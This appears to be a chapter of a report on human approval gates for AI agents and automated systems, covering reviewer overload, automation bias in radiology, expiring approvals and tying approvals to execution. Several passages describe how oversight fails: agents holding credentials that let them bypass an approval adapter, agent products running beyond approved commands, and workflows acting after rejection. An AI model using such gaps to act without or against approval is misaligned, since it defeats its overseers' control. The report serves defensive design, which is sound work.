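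The experiment can't show why this group approved so much. Its members saw requests only where they had chosen "ask", so the groups' approval rates aren't directly comparable. Perhaps writing a rule made people feel they had already done the checking, but that is a guess. Yan also added participants to this group late to even out the group sizes. Among the people recruited before that, the gap with the group that approved everything was slightly larger, at 25.0 points. The experiment took about 11 minutes online, with no real money or data at stake.

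The experiment suggests that reducing the number of requests is not enough to make a gate work. The participants with rules had about 11 decisions to make instead of 18, but they were less strict. The group that had to approve every action also let through about 40 per cent of the overreach, although 18 decisions would not have tired Turan's simulated reviewer. Some of that overreach was fairly harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, but a realistic fatigue curve should probably still start well below 1. Participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control, so a reviewer's confidence is poor evidence that a gate works.

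### When every request arrives at once

The reviewers in the earlier examples had a steady flow of work, but requests can also surge. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. The robotaxi company Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a remote worker a confirmation request before it proceeds. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the outage also caused a spike in these requests, and slow responses to the backlog added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and they had worked in smaller outages.

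More details came out at a city hearing in March 2026. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* reports nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. According to The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, just over 800 robotaxis entered the affected area, and Waymo had about 70 remote assistants for its whole service. Even with all of them on duty and no cars elsewhere needing help, each assistant would have had more than 11 cars to look after. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires. Someone had to retrieve a car by hand at least 63 times.

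Staffing an approval gate for average demand fails in such an emergency because the requests share a cause, so many arrive at once. Stanford CIS points out that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the streets could mean moving particular cars first. Answering requests in order of arrival may therefore be a poor strategy.

A water company could face a similar surge. Suppose one reviewer covers 20 plants and needs 3 minutes for each proposal. In a heatwave, all 20 models propose more chlorine at once. The reviewer needs 60 minutes but has only 59, so the last approval comes a minute too late. If chlorine levels were rising instead of falling, the reviewer would have 24 minutes, enough for only 8 plants.

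Waymo's main remedy is to give its cars more information about power cuts, so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, calls for federal rules that guarantee backup remote staff in a catastrophic failure. Fewer requests to remote staff and more people to answer them would both help, but designers must still decide what a car does while it waits.

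### When nobody answers

A gate that lets the action go ahead after a deadline doesn't count as a gate under Baum and Laux's test. Yan suggests this kind of countdown for reversible actions, with a chance to cancel or undo them, which seems reasonable. For more serious actions, *SARC* requires the system to refuse the action when the time runs out.

Refusing to act until a person approves is safe only if the system can safely stay as it is. Waymo's cars stayed where they were until somebody answered. A stationary car is usually safe for its passengers, but hundreds of them at junctions can block an ambulance. Waymo eventually had its cars pull over and park, which is a much better way to wait. Designers should choose the waiting state before they add the approval step, and check that it is still safe when the whole fleet is waiting at once.

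At the water plant, the pump keeps its current setting while the reviewer decides. This is acceptable because the independent monitor is still watching the water. For a level that is rising from 2.0 mg/L at the maximum rate, the gate could work like this:

1. **0 minutes.** The model proposes a lower dose, and the system alerts the reviewer.
2. **8 minutes.** If there is no answer, the system also alerts a second reviewer.
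3. **24 minutes.** The proposal expires. The system records it as unanswered, which is different from rejected, and nobody can approve it any more. The model has to make a new proposal from fresh readings.
4. **30 minutes.** The level reaches 3.5 mg/L, and the monitor switches the plant to its fallback controller.

If several proposals in a row expire, the system should switch to the fallback controller without waiting for the level to reach a switching point, and stay there until a reviewer returns, because the model can't do anything useful with nobody at the desk.

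An overloaded reviewer does answer, but may stop checking properly. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes a fixed cap on the time spent reviewing in each period. If *Q* is the review time that the backlog still needs, *A* the time that new submissions need and *K* the cap, then:

next backlog = max(0, *Q* + *A* − *K*)

If review time is capped at 120 minutes a shift and each shift brings 150 minutes of new work, the backlog grows by 30 minutes a shift and reaches a full shift's reviewing after four shifts. The cap protects the quality of each review and makes the overload visible, so someone has to decide what to do about it. Reid and colleagues list the choices as slowing the system down, pausing low-priority agents or adding reviewers.

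Dose proposals expire within an hour, so the water company can't carry them over to the next shift. It could put the plants with the most stable water on their fallback controllers and leave the reviewer with the rest. The reviewer should take proposals in order of the time remaining, with plants where chlorine is rising ahead of those where it is falling. SFCTA reports that Waymo has since added a form of triage.

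### Every consequential action, or only the exceptions

The best argument for having a person approve every consequential action is that any filter makes mistakes, and the reviewer never sees the actions it wrongly lets through. Yan tested an AI classifier that sorted software tools by what they could do. In a simulation of "never" rules, it missed 14 per cent of the tools it should have blocked. Sending its least confident answers to a person only reduced this to 11 per cent, because it was confident about most of its mistakes. Turan's guard was no better at separating safe actions from dangerous ones. When Turan ignored reviewer fatigue and counted one missed catastrophe as equal to 50 false alarms, the best policy was to send almost every action to a person.

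Human review can also dwindle to almost nothing when people review only exceptions. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, of which people read about 50, or one in 2,000. These checks happen after the agent has acted, but human review could also become rare at an approval gate that relies on automatic filtering.

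But reviewers have limited attention. *Queue & AI* (2026) models a team in which people check AI output as work arrives at random. When reviewers run short of time, their best response is to let more low- and medium-risk work through unchecked and to spend less effort on the risky work they still examine. An organisation that requires review of everything may therefore still end up reviewing only some of it, with busy reviewers rather than engineers choosing which. Similarly, Zhong and colleagues describe how users of coding agents often respond to constant approval requests by approving everything blindly or turning the requests off.

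Under the same model, AI relieves an overloaded team only if reviewing its work, plus the expected time to repair missed errors, takes less time than doing the work by hand. Suppose an operator can work out a dose in 10 minutes or review the AI's dose in 3, and each missed error takes an hour to put right. If reviewers miss an error in 5 per cent of proposals, the AI route takes 3 + 0.05 × 60 = 6 minutes on average. At 15 per cent it takes 12 minutes, and the team would be better off working by hand.

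The number of proposed actions should largely decide which ones wait for a person. A plant that makes a few significant dose changes a day can have a person approve all of them and has little to gain from a filter. A control room with hundreds of proposals a shift has to filter which ones a person reviews. It should also send reviewers a random sample of the proposals the filter would have let through, because otherwise nobody will find out what the filter misses.

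### Load limits, rotation and planted errors

Reid and colleagues recommend a maximum load for each reviewer, set separately for each level of risk. They don't give a number, so a control room would have to work out its own. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having someone else look at long unbroken runs of approvals. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* adds enforced breaks, shared shifts for long tasks and grouping related actions so the reviewer can judge them together. These proposals are sensible, but Yu and colleagues did not test rotation, and at a water plant it could bring in a newcomer who doesn't know which probe tends to get dirty. Rotation also doesn't help when a surge hits every reviewer at once.

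*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends tracking how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals, to find out whether approval is more than a formality. If it isn't, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the organisation's policy allows. These figures are hard to interpret alone. A falling rejection rate can mean that the reviewer is tired or that the model has improved, and the code-review study has the same ambiguity.

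Planted errors avoid this problem because the organisation already knows the right answer. Software adds a wrong proposal to the queue and stops it from taking effect even if the reviewer approves it. The water plant could imitate the dirty probe by basing a proposal on a false reading, which a reviewer who tests the water will notice. Reid and colleagues also suggest using past cases, and comparing what reviewers catch under normal load with what people find when they have plenty of time. The difference shows how much the workload reduces what reviewers catch.

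A plant needs a fair number of tests to measure how reliably a reviewer catches errors. If a reviewer catches 14 of 20 deliberately inserted errors, the measured rate is 70 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly lie between about 48 and 85 per cent. The tests also take up review time, so the plant should suspend them in an emergency. And as *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out, they measure only the kinds of error that someone thought to insert. For example, a reviewer who catches every false probe reading may still miss a dose in the wrong units.

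*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* acknowledges that testing reviewers is also a form of workplace surveillance, and managers could use the results to judge staff performance. The paper suggests responding to a missed error with a break, a change of task or retraining. Reviewers who expect punishment for a miss can protect themselves by rejecting anything doubtful, so the plant should also count how many good proposals they reject.

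## Whether the reviewer judges before or after seeing the AI output

An AI proposal can mislead even a rested reviewer with a short queue. If the screen at the water plant shows a proposed chlorine dose of 1.2 mg/L, the reviewer starts from 1.2 and looks for reasons to change it. A reviewer who works out a dose first has a figure to compare with the proposal.

Designers can arrange the two judgements in four ways:

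- The person judges first, then sees the AI output and can revise the judgement.
- The AI output comes first, and the person accepts, changes or rejects it. An ordinary approval gate works like this.
- The person and the AI judge separately, and a third party settles any disagreement.
- The AI sorts the cases before anyone looks, and its label decides how much human attention each case gets.

Nearly all the evidence on these orders comes from medical diagnosis, especially from radiologists looking for cancer.

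### What an independent second judgement is worth

Suppose two readers each miss 20 per cent of dangerous cases. If their misses are unrelated, together they miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent. If the second reader misses 60 per cent of the cases the first missed, together they miss 0.2 × 0.6 = 12 per cent, which is three times as many.

The second reader may be equally accurate overall in both situations, so testing each reader alone would not reveal the difference. If the first reader misses 20 per cent of cases, a second reader who misses 60 per cent of those and 10 per cent of the rest still misses 20 per cent overall (0.12 + 0.08).

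Two readers can miss the same case because it is hard or because one influenced the other. Changing the order in which they judge only helps with influence, and they can still miss many of the same cases even when neither influences the other. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of a commercial AI model on past mammograms. The newer version gave its highest risk score to 93.5 per cent of the cancers that screening had already found, up from 87.1 per cent with the older version. For interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds, the share was almost unchanged, at 44.5 per cent compared with 45.0 per cent.

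Part of that gap is unavoidable because some interval cancers are not visible at screening. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the earlier scans for 46 interval cancers and judged 41 per cent to be true negatives.

When either reader can stop an action, independence also increases the number of good proposals rejected. If each reader wrongly rejects 5 per cent of good proposals, together they reject nearly 10 per cent (1 − 0.95 × 0.95).

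### When people see wrong AI output first

In a 2023 experiment, Dratsch and colleagues had radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions from what appeared to be an AI system. The researchers had simulated the AI, so they could decide which suggestions were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent.

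Those drops are very large, but a real system's mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than invented ones. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single or limited studies, which don't establish how large or lasting the effect is.

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, tested radiologists with commercial AI software. Nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels that can burst) in 20 brain scans. They read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the AI's marks and once without. When they had the marks, they were told to look at them first. The AI raised at least one false alarm on half the scans.

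The three least experienced readers were certain that the false-alarm site was clear in 19 of 30 readings without the AI's marks, but in only 7 of 30 with them. The three most experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 with or without the marks. The AI also helped the least experienced readers find all of the real aneurysms, up from 69 per cent. Two radiologists said the possible legal consequences would make them feel compelled to follow up a mark they doubted.

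In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured how far experts move towards an AI's estimate. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with the AI's estimate on the screen. The AI reduced their average error. In their final answers, they gave its estimate almost as much weight as their own earlier one (0.44 against 0.55).

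In practice, the main question is often whether the percentage is above 25, the minimum for one kind of genetic test. In 67 of the 560 assisted assessments, the expert switched to the AI's side of that threshold. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 assessments and introduced one in 38, or about 7 per cent of the 560. Some experts might have changed their minds after two weeks anyway, but the study had no second round without AI to show how many.

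Half the images came with a ten-second countdown. With the countdown, reliance on the AI rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017), on a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its figure. Participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it, but their estimates in those cases were further from the truth with the countdown.

AI advice can also discourage people from admitting that they don't know, even when the advice is wrong (*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, 2026). In that study, paying people for accuracy made them more willing to override the advice, but they still said "I don't know" less often than people who had no advice. At an approval gate, "I don't know" is a useful answer because it is a reason to hold the action.

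### Direct tests of the order

The experiments above show that wrong AI output misleads people, but they don't compare seeing it first with seeing it second. Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) made that comparison in *Bias by Necessity*, using general-knowledge questions and no AI. They asked 289 people to estimate quantities such as the length of the Nile. Everyone saw a figure that was clearly too high or too low, either before or after some background information. People's estimates differed from the misleading figure by an average of 51 per cent of the gap between that figure and the truth when they saw it first, and 68 per cent when they saw it after the background. Seeing the figure first therefore kept estimates closer to it, and the difference was statistically significant.

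The effect is harder to find in medicine. Everett, Bunning and colleagues randomly assigned 70 US doctors to work through written cases with a customised GPT-4 in one of two orders (*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, preprint 2025, journal 2026). One group saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other group answered first, pasted their answers into the system and could then revise them.

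Doctors in the trial scored 85 per cent when they saw the AI output first and 82 per cent when they judged first. Those who judged first had scored 75 per cent before seeing the AI output. The 3-point difference was not significant (p = 0.22), and the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 1.7 points in favour of judging first to 7.6 points in favour of seeing the AI output first. The trial could reliably detect only a gap of about 10 points, so it doesn't show that the two orders are equal, but it does make a large benefit from judging first unlikely on cases like these. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts a doctor would act on, the group that saw the AI output first scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026).

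This AI did about as well alone as the doctors did with its help, so accepting its answer was usually right. But an approval gate is meant for cases where the AI is wrong, and we can learn little about those cases from these averages.

People don't often change an answer they have already committed to. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten trainee radiologists rated mammograms alone. Four weeks later they saw their own ratings again, along with the AI's output, and changed 9.7 per cent of them. The share of suspicious cases they caught, judged against an expert panel, rose from 72.0 to 82.3 per cent. No group reread the mammograms without the AI, so rereading may explain some of the gain.

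It may also matter whether the first opinion comes from an AI or a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists were shown the marks that a first reader had left on mammograms from 220 women. The final decision was correct 80.8 per cent of the time when the first reader was an AI and 85.0 per cent when it was a human (p = 0.028). The difference arose mainly because the AI raised more false alarms.

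However, the radiologists were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong first reading if it came from the AI rather than a person. Telling them whether the marks came from an AI or a person raised the share of errors they corrected from 13.6 to 19.1 per cent (p = 0.029). Adding such a label to an approval request takes almost no effort.

### Separate judgements and a tie-breaker

In the third order, a person and an AI judge the same case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, the answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, call this a hybrid confirmation tree. If people are right with probability *h*, the AI is right with probability *a* and all errors are independent, then:

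accuracy = *ha* + *h*(1 − *a*)*h* + (1 − *h*)*ah*

The three terms cover the cases where the person and the AI are both right, where only the person is right and the tie-breaker agrees, and where only the AI is right and the tie-breaker agrees. If *h* and *a* are both 0.8, the accuracy is 0.64 + 0.128 + 0.128 = 0.896.

Real gains are smaller, because people and AI tend to fail on the same hard cases. Berger and colleagues reused more than 41,000 human judgements from ten datasets, on subjects including skin cancer, colonoscopy and fake videos. The tie-breaker method was more accurate than giving people AI advice in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall. It needed the extra person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases. The researchers calculated these results from answers that people had given separately, so nobody actually used the method. A real tie-breaker would know that the first two had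 disagreed, and might decide differently.

Tie-breakers were also worse at rejecting the AI's wrong answers, a weakness that matters for safety and that the average hides. In about 13 of every 100 cases, the AI was wrong and the person's own judgement was right. Tie-breakers rejected the AI's answer in only 47 per cent of these, whereas people with advice kept their correct answer in 80 per cent. In about 21 of every 100 cases, the AI was right and the person was wrong. Tie-breakers chose the AI's answer in 71 per cent of these, whereas people with advice switched to it in only 34 per cent.

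Per 100 cases, the tie-breaker therefore gains about 7.8 correct answers where the AI is right (21 × 0.37) and loses about 4.3 where it is wrong (13 × 0.33). On these figures, giving advice to one person is better if wrongly following the AI does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as wrongly ignoring it. At the water plant, wrongly ignoring a proposal usually means keeping the current dose for a while, but wrongly following one could put too much chlorine in the water. A plant that uses two separate judgements could keep the current dose whenever they disagree, if that is safe, and call a second person only if the disagreement persists.

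### Letting the AI sort the cases

Sorting has the strongest evidence because researchers have tested it on real patients. In the Swedish MASAI trial, an AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* notes that the radiologists also had the AI's output to help them. In the comparison group, every mammogram had the standard two readers.

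Sánchez summarises the results for 105,934 women. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, a significant difference, and the reading workload fell by 44 per cent. The latest analysis covers interval cancers, which would have become more common if sorting had let dangerous cases through. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference that was not significant but met the trial's test for being no worse. Sensitivity was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without (p = 0.031), and the false-alarm rate was the same.

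MASAI changed both the sorting and what the radiologists saw, so it can't show how much each change contributed. ScreenTrustCAD hid the AI's results from the radiologists, but a high enough AI score sent a case to joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This also did better than standard double reading, so screening can benefit from AI whether or not radiologists see its output as they read.

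In the German PRAIM study, radiologists saw some AI output before judging an examination and some only afterwards. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the study, which followed more than 460,000 women and 119 radiologists. The AI labelled the least suspicious examinations "normal" in the worklist. For the most suspicious ones, it showed nothing until the radiologist had finished reading, and then raised an alert only if the radiologist had found nothing. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Without the alerts, the second radiologist might have caught some of these cancers. After adjustment for differences between the groups, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without.

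The alert appeared after the radiologist had judged the examination, as its designers intended, but the "normal" label appeared beforehand. Radiologists could choose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer or their usual software. Some read the "normal" examinations in the AI viewer and then read the rest in their usual software, where no alert could appear. They switched because the AI viewer at first lacked a zoom function that helps with difficult images, and because notes made in one viewer did not display properly in the other.

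Some of the riskiest cases thus missed the safeguard because of the label. The comparison group included 3,140 examinations suspicious enough to trigger an alert that nobody could see, though not all of them were in that group because of the labels. The habit also biased the study so badly that the researchers had to change their statistical analysis.

A designer who wants reviewers to judge before seeing the AI's output has to check everything that could reveal it. If an approval request arrives marked "routine", or near the top of a list sorted by the model's risk score, the reviewer already knows the model's assessment.

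### When the person's opinion steers the AI

If the reviewer judges first, the AI's analysis can also lose its independence. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the doctors who answered first gave their answers to the AI along with the case. In a sample of those cases, all three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent analysis 48 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when the AI went first. Doctors could easily mistake this agreement for confirmation.

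In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested how a clinician's opinion affects AI models' diagnoses, using 61 published cases and eight models in 21 configurations. They told the models to do their own analysis even when the case included a clinician's opinion. An expert's opinion raised the share of answers that included the correct diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points on average, partly because the models could copy the diagnosis from the expert's list. A misleading opinion lowered the share by 5.4 points.

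A misleading opinion from a clinician reduced accuracy by anywhere from 29.8 points, for GPT-4o, to almost nothing, for one version of Gemini 3 Pro. In some model families, the versions that reasoned for longer were harder to mislead. Telling the model that the clinician was uncertain recovered much of the lost accuracy. Newer models have since replaced most of the models tested.

A simpler remedy is to run the model before it receives the person's opinion, lock its answer, and hide that answer until the person has given theirs. PRAIM's alerts worked much like this, as the AI had already analysed the images when the radiologist opened them.

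### Choosing an order

For large screening programmes, the trials support letting AI sort cases and give some support to showing alerts only after the reader has committed to a judgement. They don't show that judging first improves average accuracy, and judging first may reduce it where the AI is much better than the person. In one of Berger and colleagues' datasets, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51 per cent of the time, close to chance, while the AI managed 87 per cent, so those people needed to take more of the AI's advice.

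*Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a proposal by Harvard researcher Pranav Rajpurkar in which the order varies by case. Rajpurkar found that 227 radiologists did no better on average with AI help, because they gave its output too little weight. Rajpurkar suggests that the AI should read the cases it is confident about and clinicians should read the rest, seeing the AI's output only when they are unsure.

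Judging first takes somewhat longer. In Everett and colleagues' study, doctors spent an average of 631 seconds on a case when they saw the AI output first and 688 when they judged first, a difference that was not significant. Excluding six doctors who had not followed the instructions raised the judge-first average to 723 seconds and made the difference significant (p = 0.016). In Kim and colleagues' study, radiologists took 136 seconds per scan with the AI's marks and 179 without them.

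Having reviewers judge first takes extra time, but it also shows how the AI changes their decisions. In *When is using AI the rational choice?*, Lehner and Yeo (2025) give an illustrative calculation in which, per 1,000 patients, AI helps clinicians find 25 cancers they would have missed and makes them miss 10 they would have found. They warn that experts looking back at an AI error may wrongly believe they would have avoided it. A judgement recorded before the expert saw the AI output can show whether that belief is right.

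None of these studies involved plant operators or people approving the actions of AI agents, so any advice for them is inference. At the water plant, having the reviewer judge first looks worthwhile, because significant dose changes come up only a few times a day and working out a dose might add a minute to a 3-minute review. In the dirty-probe example, a reviewer who had tested the water by hand would enter a rise of 0.4 and would then be very unlikely to miss the difference from the model's proposal of 1.2. A reviewer who relied on the dirty probe would also arrive at 1.2, whether before or after seeing the model's proposal, so a separate source of information probably matters more than the order.

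In a heatwave, a reviewer covering 20 plants is already short of time, so the extra minute is harder to spare. The company could show the proposal first at most plants and ask for a separate judgement only where the two probes disagree.

Someone approving a coding agent's work can't write the whole change before reading it, but they could list the files the task should touch, and software could flag any others. Yan's experiment gives reason for caution, because people who wrote permission rules in advance went on to approve more overreach. Those rules were general, though, and a prediction about one task might work better. A team could test this by planting a few changes to files unrelated to the task.

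## Making the approval decide what is executed

When a reviewer at a water plant clicks "approve", the click adds a line to a database. The chlorine dose changes only when other software sends the pump a command. If that software doesn't check the database first, the reviewer can reject a dose and the pump will still deliver it.

Before AI agents, a person's own login usually tied approval to execution. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programmer who reviews a change to software and then merges it into the main version. The merge required the programmer's login, so the same person approved the change and carried it out. An AI agent may hold that login itself while the person reviews the change on another screen. The merge can then go ahead whatever the person decides.

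An agent can also do something other than what the user approved. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories about three AI agent products, all for faults that the makers have since fixed. In 12 of them, the product went beyond what the user had approved, for example by running a command with extra arguments that the approval screen left out. In the other 5, something changed after the approval. For example, one product would still run an approved script after someone had rewritten its contents.

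### The two duties of a gate

*Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) sets out two duties for an approval gate. First, rejected work must not happen, even if the system later reverses it. Second, approved work must be completed within a set time, provided the approval still stands, its conditions still hold and the action is still possible.

A gate must execute approved actions and prevent rejected ones, and it can do one perfectly while failing completely at the other. In 100 test cases, software that never acted prevented all 100 rejected actions but completed none of the approved ones. Software that always acted did the reverse. Many real decisions involve both duties because a person approves one action and rejects another.

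The second duty can matter as much for safety as the first. If chlorine is rising and an approved cut in the dose never reaches the pump, the level keeps rising while the reviewer believes the problem is solved.

### Three places where a decision gets lost

Deng and colleagues looked for failures in the AI model, the framework that runs it and the workflow around it. They judged each test by the changes in the business records, ignoring the agent's report of its actions.

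The test used a simulated online shop where customers cancel orders, exchange goods and change addresses. Three models each handled 100 cases twice, once with an approval and once with a rejection. They completed 293 of the 300 approved actions and carried out none of the 300 rejected ones. In one of the seven failures, the model cancelled the first of two orders and then requested approval for the second, which the customer had already given. Another failure was arguably good behaviour, because the model had found a price difference and requested the customer's confirmation. In 3,300 further runs with approvals only, about 2 per cent of the approved actions remained unfinished.

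The frameworks lost far more approved actions. CrewAI, a framework for building AI agents, failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved actions after a pause. The fault appeared when work had split into parallel branches that had to rejoin, or when the framework had to choose the next route. CrewAI saved its data while it waited for the person and recorded the approval correctly, but when it resumed, it no longer treated the approved step as due and never ran it. After Deng and colleagues fixed how CrewAI tracked pending steps, it carried out all 672 actions. The unrepaired version had also blocked all 672 rejected actions, so a test that used only rejections would have missed the fault.

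Google's Agent Development Kit had a different fault. When two cancellations were waiting for approval and the person approved both in one reply, the kit carried out only one. This happened in all three tasks with all three models, but never when the approvals arrived separately.

Deng and colleagues tested public workflows for n8n, a tool that links apps into automatic sequences. They tried 100 and could make a fair comparison in 59. Four of those 59 acted after a rejection. Three waited for the person's answer but never checked what it was, so they sent a customer a reply, queued a video for production and published a social media post. The fourth followed its rejection route, but a step on that route set the status to "Approved". Changing the status to "Pending" fixed it. All four workflows contained an approval step, so an inspector who checked only for that step would have passed them.

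These tests do not measure how common such faults are in deployment, because Deng and colleagues chose cases likely to expose problems, ran the same tasks many times and picked workflows whose approval steps they could interpret. But their method is easy to copy. The water company could connect the system to a dummy pump, run every route once with an approval and once with a rejection, and check what the pump does each time.

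### Guarded commits step by step

Bindschaedler and colleagues propose a design in which an action cannot run without a matching decision. It depends on credential separation, meaning that only one small program, the commit adapter, holds the credential (the password or token) that an outside system requires before it carries out the protected action.

At the water plant, the adapter would sit beside the limit check, on the plant's side of the channel from the AI component. The pump controller would accept the model's dose changes only through the adapter. The fallback controller would keep its own access to the pump because it has to work without approval.

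A dose change would go through these steps:

1. **Start.** A program called the transaction manager fixes the version of the approval rules that applies. It also fixes which earlier entries in the record the decision may rely on. The AI component can change neither.
2. **Plan.** The system lays out the steps that lead to the action. A validator rejects any plan with a route that avoids the required approval gate.
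3. **Review.** The reviewer sees a fixed set of evidence and approves, edits or rejects the dose. The system stores the decision, the evidence and a digital fingerprint of the exact command in a ledger that software can add to but not rewrite.
4. **Check.** The adapter compares the command with the stored decision.
5. **Action.** If they match, the adapter sends the command. It can use each decision only once.

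The check in step 4 has four conditions, and all of them must hold:

- **The right gate on the right route.** The steps that the system actually took must include a decided approval gate of the type that this action requires. An approval on some other route doesn't count.
- **The same rules and record.** The reviewer must have decided under the rules and ledger entries fixed at the start.
- **The same command.** The command must match the fingerprint of what the reviewer approved. If the reviewer changed a rise of 0.4 mg/L to 0.3, only the 0.3 version can run.
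- **Valid shortcuts.** If the decision came from an earlier approval or an automatic rule, the case must meet the conditions for using it. For example, the adapter must confirm that small dose changes exempt from review are still within their 0.3 mg/L total.

If any condition fails, the adapter blocks the action. Depending on the fault, the system then revalidates the plan or seeks a new decision.

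### Results on recorded decisions

Bindschaedler and colleagues tried the design on 271,035 recorded decisions from three public collections. They reconstructed the records their system would have kept, then calculated how many reviews it could have skipped and how often the result would have differed from the human's recorded decision.

| | Code changes | Translations | Writing suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
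| Recorded decisions | 33,056 | 236,532 | 1,447 |
| Reviews skipped by reusing decisions | 0.9% | 16.8% | 72.0% |
| Disagreement, as a share of all decisions | 0.04% | 5.3% | 27.6% |
| Reviews skipped with automatic rules added | 8.5% | 25.0% | 72.0% (no rule) |
| Disagreement, as a share of all decisions | 0.1% | 10.6% | 27.6% |

The translation rule worked badly. It skipped review for short passages on low-risk subjects if they used the right glossary terms and had a consistent structure. This raised the share of skipped reviews by 8.21 percentage points and disagreement with the recorded human outcome by 5.20 points, so about 63 per cent of the added cases (5.20 ÷ 8.21) differed from that outcome. Human translators had often smoothed clumsy sentences or moved phrases, and the rule didn't check whether a passage needed either change. The ledger records the source of each decision, so the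 researchers could trace the extra disagreement to this rule.

Some of these disagreements may not be errors, since two good translators may edit the same passage differently. But a rule whose decisions differ from people's this often cannot replace their review.

Bindschaedler and colleagues did not test the parts of their design that would have to stop a determined agent. They ran no live system and did not attack the adapter or try to steal its credential. The public records contained no proof of the reviewers' authority, so the researchers could test the authority check only with made-up data. Their plan validator sorted all 999 artificial plans correctly, but they had inserted the faults in those plans themselves. They also warn that coding agents typically run commands where they can access the user's own credentials. An agent with that access can bypass the adapter, in which case the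 four conditions give no protection.

The design was made for documents and software, which can be kept unchanged between approval and use. A water plant keeps changing after the approval, and none of the four conditions involves checking the water.

### When an approval goes stale

At 10:00 the example plant is treating 100,000 litres an hour and the chlorine level is 2.0 mg/L. The reviewer approves an extra 40 grams of chlorine an hour, which would raise the level by 0.4 mg/L. A network fault delays the command until 10:20, by which time the flow has halved to 50,000 litres an hour. The pump has adjusted its basic dose to match, but the approved extra is still 40 grams an hour. That now raises the level by 0.8 mg/L, to 2.8 mg/L instead of 2.4 mg/L.

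This is a stale approval, one given for conditions that no longer hold when the action is carried out. The command still matches its fingerprint. The limit check adds the proposed 0.4 to the current 2.0 and passes the command, and the independent monitor does nothing below 3.5 mg/L. People would drink water with twice the approved rise in chlorine, and no alarm would sound. If the reviewer had approved a rise of 1.0 mg/L, the level would rise toward 4.0 mg/L and the monitor would have to intervene.

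In October 2017, a fault in the Iridium satellite network delayed air traffic control clearances by hours, and some reached the wrong flight, FlightGlobal reports. One aircraft climbed 1,000 feet on a clearance meant for the flight it had operated previously, according to OPSGROUP, a network for flight crews and operators.

One protection is an expiry time. Airways New Zealand's *Latency Monitor Implementation in NZZO FIR* (2022) describes a 300-second limit for these messages over the ocean. Boeing-type systems show the crew an older message with a warning, while Airbus-type systems hide it and prompt the controller to resend it or call by voice. Airways New Zealand sent 106,738 messages in a year, about a third of them to Airbus aircraft, and received about two rejections a month. A software bug had also caused the rejection of two messages only 14 and 16 seconds old.

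A five-minute expiry would have stopped the plant's 10:20 command. It would not have stopped a command that arrived at 10:04 if the flow had halved at 10:02. It would have blocked the 10:20 command even if nothing had changed.

The alternative is to check what has changed. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of doing this for 16 computing tasks, such as restarting a job or deleting a file. Another program changed something just before each action ran. The strictest check blocked the action if anything in the system had changed. The second blocked it if the record the agent had read had a new version number. The third rechecked only the facts that made the action safe.

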